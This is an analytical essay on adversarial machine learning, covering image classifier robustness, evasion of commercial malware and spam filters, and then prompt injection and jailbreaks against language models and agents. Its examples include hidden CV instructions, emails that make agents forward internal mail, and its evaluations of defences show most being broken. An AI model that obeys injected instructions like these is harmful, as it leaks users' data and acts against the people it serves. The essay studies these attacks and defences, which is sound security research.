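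The worst case for a given change is a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement, with everything on the far side labelled wrongly. This puts the wrong 10% of the cloud exactly where the moved cloud will gain the most. For 90% of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary has to be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. If the cloud moves a distance d towards it, the share still labelled "stop" is

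Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

After a move of 0.3, the share for "stop" is about 75%. After a move of 0.64, the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the share is exactly half. For any shorter move, "stop" keeps its majority. With any other boundary consistent with the 90% figure, the share would be at least as large.

The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone. The developer can't know p exactly and has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a cautious estimate of p, which kept the chance of issuing a false certificate to at most 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while classifying it without a certificate needed only about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

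| Guaranteed radius | Photographs classified correctly with that guarantee | Correct without any guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. In 2022, Carlini and other researchers raised the figure for a radius of 0.5 to 71%. They removed the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network mostly used to generate images, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier.

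The guarantees cover only very small changes. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value completely, or 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255 each. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by one level gives a length of about 1.5, which exceeds both that radius and the 0.64 in the example. A sticker that a driver would notice exceeds them by far more.

The certificate also covers only one image at a time and guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. An attacker can still look for an ordinary photograph that the model misclassifies and send it repeatedly, as in Goodfellow's example with 10,000 submissions. Because the program declines to answer when the vote among noisy copies is too close, an attacker can sometimes make it decline with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. A sign reader that gives no answer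 may be safer than one that gives the wrong answer, but the attacker has still stopped it from working.

### Standings on the benchmarks

Since 2020 a public leaderboard called RobustBench has compared defences using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Its best-known ranking uses the same photographs as Mądry's group and the same limit of 8 levels per pixel. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under attack, compared with Mądry's 45.8%, and about 94% on unaltered images. They still used adversarial training, but with much larger networks and many extra training images produced by a generative model. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, another group reported about 71% accuracy under attack that year after training on a collection of around a billion images.

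These gains are real, but they took a lot of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from their results that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% however much computing anyone added. They found that people would do about as well, because some of the permitted changes damage these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fits. The leaderboard's figures are upper limits on robustness, like any other test result. Its fixed set of attacks can't replace studying each defence individually, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend.

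*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but that it takes a lot of computation for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. The paper finds no defence that is proven, robust in practice and able to protect large models that handle both text and images.

### Patching superhuman Go programs

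The board game Go is a good test of whether models become more robust as they become more capable, because the best programs are far stronger than any person, the rules define exactly which moves are allowed, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their attacker could consult KataGo's network while choosing its moves. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

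KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the improved version and two defences of their own: training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with a different type, a vision transformer. The two versions trained against attacks did much better against known attackers. But new attackers, trained separately against each of the three versions, won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against the repeatedly trained version, and 78% against the vision transformer. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the original ring.

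Becoming stronger at Go had therefore not made the programs robust, even to a narrow family of attacks that their developers knew about. The attackers needed a lot of computing and access to the target program, and the defences made some of the attacks harder to find. Mądry's experiments and the newer benchmark results suggest that larger networks do help when developers train them against attacks. But in Go, as with images, the defenders mostly learned to stop attacks they had already seen, and lost when the attacker could train again against the finished defence.

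## Doubts about the research and evidence from real systems, 2018 to 2026

Most researchers defending image classifiers assumed that the attacker starts with an ordinary picture and may change each pixel only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers have to obey that rule. They counted well over fifty defence papers that adopted it, and knew of none that used it to protect a real system. Goodfellow was one of the paper's five authors, although he disagreed with part of the argument.

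### What real attackers can change

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they may send to the model.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
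| Non-suspicious input | Send anything that looks ordinary to a person | Walking past guards and a face recognition camera in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Send anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Send anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no convincing example of a real product where an attack would fail unless the change to the input was invisible. A subtle change may help an attacker because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who can't find one can use an obvious change instead. For example, pirates were already cropping video of boxing matches or adding borders to evade copyright detection, and their viewers didn't mind.

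Even when researchers named a realistic target, the attacker often had an easier option. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works from every angle and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines could design a number plate that software misreads, but a person may then review the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs would stop both the software and the reviewer from reading it.

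Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defence against small changes helps against a less restricted attacker. They used the digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The attacker could repaint the background but not any pixel within two steps of a bright one, so the digit stayed readable. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder attack, which needed no information about the model, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle and tried again until the classifier got the digit wrong. The median number of tries was six.

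They concluded that a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs should be assumed to make a system less secure, since an attacker can look for ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong. Goodfellow disagreed in a separate passage of the paper, arguing that security depends less on how many mistakes a model makes than on how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered version of each image, a tiny share of all possible inputs, but that version fools most undefended models. A model that makes slightly more mistakes on ordinary inputs could therefore be safer if attacks are common enough.

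### Testing the whole system

Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing deployed products. They wrote that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to a model's input, and that those who can are not limited to them. They argued that simpler attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. They cited an experiment in which other researchers made a car stop or leave its lane by projecting pictures of signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around the road.

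Studying the whole system also revealed protections that tests of a single model would miss. Attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew all the software and every parameter, so a system could stop answering after several suspicious inputs. With video, an object designed to fool the model often fooled it in some frames but not others, so sudden changes in a label could serve as a warning.

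Evtimov and colleagues did not name the products or publish success rates, so outsiders can't check how often these protections would work. But their evidence is unusual because few researchers have had full access to a system with millions of users.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

At the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar on the security of machine learning, several participants from industry said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) set out to test this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Some of them worked at security companies or at Meta, which gave them access to information that academics rarely see.

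Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples or by an attacker computing gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which the company's experts had to check by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the others closely and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

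This is good evidence that simple tricks work on a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained only pages near the detector's decision boundary. Biggio's gradient attack doesn't stop at that boundary, so the detector could have confidently classified a phishing page made with it as legitimate, which would have kept the page out of the 9,000.

Attackers face another obstacle in Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the filter by sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The filter's response is also delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not know which one blocked a message. These responses are too unclear for an attacker to use in training a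 substitute model.

Researchers usually measure the effort behind a black-box attack by the number of queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues argued that this leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. A real attacker with little time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

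Academic papers rarely considered such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against those attacks, among 1,549 from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that monitor networks for intruders. Outsiders can't see the parameters of such a system or send it trial queries. Many of the traffic measurements it uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one freely. The paper describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the most practical attack.

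### Small changes as a test case

In his 2018 keynote, Goodfellow called experiments with small input changes the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He had never claimed that these experiments modeled real threats.

In his view, the limit on each change is meant to keep the original label valid, not to make the change invisible, so the limit should be as large as possible without allowing the correct answer to change. The objection that real attackers don't need invisible changes therefore doesn't apply to this use of the experiments.

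Goodfellow's argument depends on whether anything learned on the test case carried over. The defences did not, but a training technique derived from adversarial examples did best in a 2018 comparison of methods for learning from mostly unlabelled data. The criticism is therefore strongest against papers that presented resistance to small changes as security for real products. Gilmer and colleagues themselves suggested that such work could continue as research on machine learning, without the security claims.

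### Attacks on commercial products

In July 2019, two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry. Cylance used a neural network to classify programs, along with a mechanism for recognising trusted ones. The researchers found that certain strings of text made Cylance rate a program as much safer, and they appended these strings to malicious files, just as spammers had added innocuous words to email in the good-word attack. The extra text did not change what the malware did.

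The researchers reported that the Cylance bypass worked for all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the project took about a week, including the blog post. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and says Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests. CERT/CC warned that even an unsophisticated attacker could use the method, but recorded no case of criminals doing so.

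Cylance learned of the bypass on the day of publication and sent customers an automatic update three days later. It added a check for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected this to stop the published strings from working and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and it advised customers to use other kinds of protection as well.

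The same year, researchers at Silent Break Security copied part of Proofpoint's mail filter, which wrote spam scores into the header of each message. They collected these scores, trained a model to reproduce them, and used the copy to write messages that the real filter would score more favourably. The headers gave them numerical scores instead of the yes-or-no answers that Lowd and Meek's spammer had needed by the thousands.

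Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity. The company said that the copied part of the filter detected spam, not malware, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer filter that adapts to each recipient. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but its advice was sensible. It told customers to reject mail sent to nonexistent addresses, because another server might otherwise return the message to the attacker with the scores attached. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. Both measures keep the scores from the attacker, but they don't make the model harder to fool.

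An attack on Gmail, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), did use gradients. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type, then sends the attachment to a malware detector for that type. Google had published Magika, so the researchers could study it directly. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it 90% of the time, and Gmail could then send it to the wrong detector. The researchers worked with Google to deploy a stronger version of Magika. Against that version, an attacker with a lot of computing power who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

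The Gmail attack supports Evtimov's argument for studying whole systems, because the researchers got past the malware detectors by fooling a different model. It also weakens the argument that real attackers lack access to gradients, because they have that access whenever a company uses a model that anyone can download.

Researchers carried out all three of these attacks, and none is known to have caused losses. Criminals, however, attacked a tax authority's face recognition system and caused losses that MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, puts at more than $77 million. Two people in China obtained photographs of other people's faces, turned them into videos, and fed the videos to the system in place of live camera footage. They then issued fake invoices through the tax system. They did not need to know anything about the model's parameters. The attack was partly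 a case of the older problem of false sources, since a reliable check that the footage came from a live camera would have stopped it.

### How ATLAS labels its cases

MITRE's ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, labels a case an "incident" if a malicious attacker carried it out and an "exercise" if researchers did so to test or demonstrate a weakness. PromptRiskDB's copies of two ATLAS records, *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* and *ProofPoint Evasion*, are both labeled "exercise". Both attacks worked on commercial products, so the label does not mean that an attack was unrealistic.

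ATLAS also grades attack techniques by maturity. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. Users can filter the database by these grades, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. Cunningham and Dotter also report more than 20 new case studies and a change to monthly updates. Much of the new material is about language models and agents.

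The number of cases in ATLAS is therefore a poor measure of crime. MITRE (2024) described an earlier group of additions as a mix of real attacks and realistic exercises. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed ATLAS cases and well-known papers that claimed to describe practical attacks. In some of these, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker would want.

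### What practitioners know and do

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer of machine learning models and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

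When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation was supposed to choose one.) The researchers suspected that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users poisoned Tay simply by sending it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse itself.

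The sample was not representative. Ten of the 28 organisations were in cybersecurity, none was a startup, and most were based in the United States or Europe. Security companies are presumably better prepared than most, so the results may understate the problem. Anderson (2021) contrasted more than 2,300 papers written in six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations were not equipped to protect their models, in the abstract for a talk titled *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*. That figure matches Kumar's and probably comes from the same interviews, so it should not count as separate evidence.

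Later studies also found little awareness of attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) summarises a study in which Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 practitioners. Almost two thirds rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, cites 15 earlier interviews that had turned up evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI systems in use. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues then surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, comparing the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with how companies use AI. They found that all six could apply in practice, but that researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would seldom have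 in reality.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students. Five of the professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Professionals who had studied or worked in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning had no statistically significant link with concern. The students tried two security exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Nine students had already learned about attacks on websites from such exercises, but only one had learned about attacks on models that way.

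The link between security training and concern is only suggestive, because the study had 12 volunteers and ran several statistical tests. The study also doesn't directly measure a gap between industry and academia, because the professionals and the students answered different questions. It does fit Kumar's earlier finding that many security analysts assumed popular machine learning libraries already protected them from attack. If model builders don't think about attackers and security analysts assume the library handles them, nobody may be checking whether the models are protected.

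### Why are there so few known attacks?

Criminals may have little use for the attacks that researchers study because they have easier options. The phishing pages, the 2021 contest and the tax fraud support this explanation, since in each case people fooled a working system with knowledge of the trade or simple tricks. An attacker who can do that has no reason to spend weeks training a substitute model.

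More sophisticated attacks may also happen without anyone recognising them. A successful evasion may appear in the records only as an ordinary message that the filter accepted. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect an attack on a model or respond to one, and a company that did detect one might prefer not to publicise it. Appel says that attacks on learned systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise, but gives no count. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that real attackers might compute gradients after all, and called for better methods of investigating adversarial examples after an attack.

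The absence of public cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare if most attacks would go unrecognised or unreported. If there were 100 independent gradient-based attacks, each with a 1% chance of being recognised and made public, the chance of having no public case would be about 37%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be only about 0.003%. The absence of cases is therefore better evidence that attacks are rare in malware, which analysts routinely take apart after an infection, than in lending or advertising, where nobody may investigate a model's mistakes.

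Better reporting could help settle the question. In September 2024, MITRE opened a website for sharing AI incidents, which it says it shares in anonymised form so that companies can learn from one another. NIST's *AI Incident Management* sets out plans to update the standard procedures for responding to cyberattacks to cover attacks on AI.

For now, the evidence favours the explanation that attackers have easier options, because researchers have seen simple methods work on real systems. A defender with a limited budget should deal with those methods first. But this explanation depends on sophisticated attacks being difficult, and they may be getting easier. If AI can help one person turn a software flaw into a working attack in a week, as Wiz reported of PHP2Shell, it can probably also help someone with little training copy a filter and search for its mistakes.

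## Language models and the return of the problem, 2022 to 2026

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to sort job applications. The recruiter's software sends the model an instruction to score each CV against the job's requirements, followed by the CV's text. One applicant adds a line in white letters on a white background, asking for the CV to be approved. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may give the CV a top score.

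The program assembled the prompt as its programmer intended, and the applicant used a real name and address. The attack, known since 2022 as prompt injection, works because the model follows text in the CV as if it were an instruction. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who uses the CV example, notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, puts prompt injection first on its list of attacks on applications built with language models.

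In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its designer's rules, for example by asking for instructions to build a weapon. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who attacks whom. The user carries out a jailbreak, and the likely victims are members of the public, whereas a prompt injection comes from someone else and the user is the victim. A model can't always recognise an injection by looking for harmful requests. Asking a model to approve a CV is ordinary, for example, but the request is illegitimate when it comes from the applicant.

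Writers use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* counts the discovery of the hidden instructions behind Microsoft's New Bing as prompt injection, although people found them by typing into the chatbot themselves. Many specialists call such cases direct injection and the CV case indirect injection.

### One sequence of tokens

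A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. It takes a sequence of tokens t₁, …, tₙ and computes a probability for every possible next one:

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ)

The program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. In the recruiter's prompt, the first few tokens come from the recruiter and the rest from the applicant, but they all go into the same calculation, and nothing in the formula records who wrote which token.

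In December 2025 David C argued that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps commands separate from data in a database. Some processors enforce a similar separation in memory by tagging each area with its purpose. A language model has no separate stage for handling instructions, so there is nowhere to enforce such a separation.

He therefore prefers to compare prompt injection with the confused deputy problem. But he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks nobody can fix it the way programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

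This is a strong argument that today's models have no built-in boundary, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they can never acquire one, which David C doesn't treat as certain. A model can tell French from English within a single sequence without any label outside the text, and it might learn to tell a recruiter's instruction from an applicant's in the same way. But an attacker will look for text that the model misjudges, whereas nobody writes French to pass it off as English.

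### Can training create the boundary?

OpenAI and others train their models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from a web page or document has no authority. The model must be able to distinguish these sources, so developers put markers between the parts of a prompt.

StruQ, a defence from 2024, makes the markers harder to forge. It reserves special tokens for them, deletes any copies from the untrusted text, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the part marked as data. Meta SecAlign, a later defence, trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's request over those that follow an injected one. Its designers reported that 2% of attacks in a standard set of injection attacks succeeded.

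Other researchers have changed the network itself. In 2025 Egor Zverev and colleagues published ASIDE, a method that applies a fixed rotation to the list of numbers representing each token of data. The network therefore receives the word "approve" in one form from an instruction and in another from a document. An attacker who controls only the document cannot remove that difference. The researchers found that models built this way were better at separating instructions from data and resisting injections in tests, without special safety training.

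ASIDE guarantees the label, but the model still has to learn from examples what to do with text labelled as data. It could learn a rule that fails on unusual text, as image classifiers did.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or injections, using attacks designed to break them. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences of image classifiers. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated attack.

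In each of their automated attacks, a program proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to propose a better text. In one version, a language model wrote the proposals and a second one graded them from 1 to 10. In another, they retrained the attacking model on its scores.

| Defence | How it should work | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text | Above 95% |
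| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording found by an optimiser | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Reserves markers and trains the model to respect them | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's request | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
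| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten defend against injections. The rates come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks from the fixed list.

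The detectors failed as image detectors had, because an attacker can search for a text that fools both the detector and the model. Many of the successful texts read like routine office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still thought detectors were worth having, because they stop careless attackers.

The tests favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, gave the attack access to the detectors' confidence scores, and counted an attack as successful even if the agent failed to finish the user's task. They defend this as the normal standard in security, where a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented computers does not count as strong. The results refute the claim that these defences stop a determined attacker, but they are weaker evidence of how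 often a casual one would succeed.

### Why people did better than algorithms

The group also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an agent to find while doing an office task, such as handling messages or travel bookings, and watched what it did. They beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where the researchers could compare the contestants with the automated search, the contestants together succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

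That comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, so it doesn't show that a single person would do better. Most submissions failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% succeeded on any of the six models tested. Against PromptGuard, submissions succeeded more often than they did with no defence on five of the six models. Contestants chose where to spend their effort, so these rates are a poor guide to how much protection a defence adds.

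The ranking was reversed for images, because hardly anyone could work out by hand which of 150,000 pixel values to raise and which to lower, whereas a single gradient calculation gives the answer.

Gradient attacks rely on small changes to the input, which words don't allow. There is nothing halfway between "approve" and "reject", and replacing one word with another can change a model's answer a lot or not at all. An attack can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent a token, but following it usually leads to a point that matches no real token, so the attack has to switch to a nearby token and test whether that helped. GCG, the best-known method of this kind, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to choose about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it against the defense RPO and succeeded 96% of the time, but they generally found gradient methods unreliable on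 text.

Attacks on agents are also harder to score. An image attack can measure progress by a rise in the probability of the wrong label, even from 2% to 3%. An agent either sends the forbidden email or doesn't, so an attacking program whose attempts all fail has no measure of which came closest. Grades from a second language model help, but imperfectly. Against StruQ, the attacking program raised its score just by repeating a phrase many times, which was no evidence of whether the defence worked.

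People, on the other hand, have a lifetime of practice at persuasion, which is the skill the attack requires. A contestant can work out from an agent's reply what kept it from complying, then offer a more convincing reason. Language models are trained on text in which people give reasons and act on them, so an argument that works on a colleague may also work on a model.

The slowness of text attacks also holds back adversarial training, the best defence found in work on images. Generating fresh attacks at every training step, as Mądry's group did, would take an enormous amount of computation when each example needs thousands of queries, so developers tend to train on attacks collected beforehand. Collecting more attacks may not help. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier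 to hijack, and that a large collection may consist mostly of one attack repeated.

### Injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish how often prompt injections succeed against a model when they release it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a benchmark that the testing company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI institutes. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan picked from public contests because they worked on several models.

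Injection attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases when the attacker had one try and in 1.0% when the attacker had 15. With 15 tries, attackers succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and in 24% to 53% against most others. Anthropic published this comparison itself, and the conditions may have differed between companies. But the gap is large, and is among the best evidence that developers can make injections succeed much less often.

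Nasr and colleagues criticised fixed-list tests like this one. Anthropic cites their paper on this point and therefore also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. The newest version of Shade practised on the same 40 programming scenarios it was tested on, and had 200 tries at each. The table shows the results for models that reason before answering, with and without probes, which check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

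| Model | Successful tries, no probes | Successful tries, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The same model has an attack success rate of 0.1% or 57%, depending on the test. Anthropic regards the second test as harsher than real conditions, because a real attacker doesn't know the exact task in advance and might be noticed after a few dozen failures. That argument is reasonable for an attack on one company's private system, but less convincing for a popular product, which an attacker can buy and practise on at home.

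All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in this test came through an older model. When Anthropic's classifier flags a dangerous request about hacking, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1. This happened with about 64% of the requests, and the published figures imply that nearly 90% of the attacks in those cases succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

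Zero in 2,826 is the most encouraging result so far for the idea that training can create a boundary. But the classifier may have diverted the requests that carried the most effective attacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. The episode also matches what Evtimov's group found in older products, where the weak point was often the way several models worked together. Here, a safeguard against one kind of misuse passed requests to a model that was more vulnerable to injection.

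Attacks succeeded much less often in other settings. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded. In 110 web-browsing scenarios, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without extra safeguards, and none succeeded with Anthropic's strongest set, called auto mode. Experts had written the browsing attacks against an earlier model, though, so the browsing test measured whether old attacks carry over to a newer one.

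A system that withstands every attack in a test can still be vulnerable. *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a company working for Anthropic made 720 attempts to attack Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in auto mode, and none succeeded. In late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked in up to 80% of runs.

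Figures from other companies are hard to compare with these. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 35 indirect injections worked. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model was still vulnerable despite perfect scores on every other known benchmark. Companies also release new models faster than outsiders can examine them. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

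### From wrong answers to actions

The recruiter's model could only give a bad score. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can also send mail, change files or spend money. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel as saying that most organisations are "deploying agents faster than they can govern them". In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. In this mode, Claude Code takes many actions without asking first.

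Personal assistants that read a user's email are an obvious target because anyone can send the user a message. In Anthropic's example, an email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal correspondence, and the agent does so when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. If the assistant can also shop, an attacker could make it buy something, and Gray Swan's benchmark tests for unwanted payments, among other harms.

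The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. If a message works on 0.1% of the agents that read it, and the outcomes are independent, sending it to 1,000 inboxes gives a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice the outcomes aren't independent, since many people use the same model, so a given message may fail on nearly all agents or work on a large share of them.

Researchers have found such flaws in widely used products. One of them, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot and received a CVE number in 2025. An outsider could send an email that made the assistant leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customers who had been harmed.

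In 2025, the security company Legit Security showed that hidden text in a project could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, reveal secrets from a programmer's private code through the images it displayed. GitHub responded by stopping the assistant from displaying images. This closed that route for leaking data, but the model remained as easy to mislead as before.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, and another planted false material in an agent's memory. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing injection tools aimed at agents.

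Bruce Schneier, who had warned in 2000 about feeding false input to automated processes, wrote in August 2025, as quoted by Willison (2025), "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Injection success rates have fallen considerably since then, at least on fixed tests, but no developer has shown that its agents withstand an attacker who can keep trying.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

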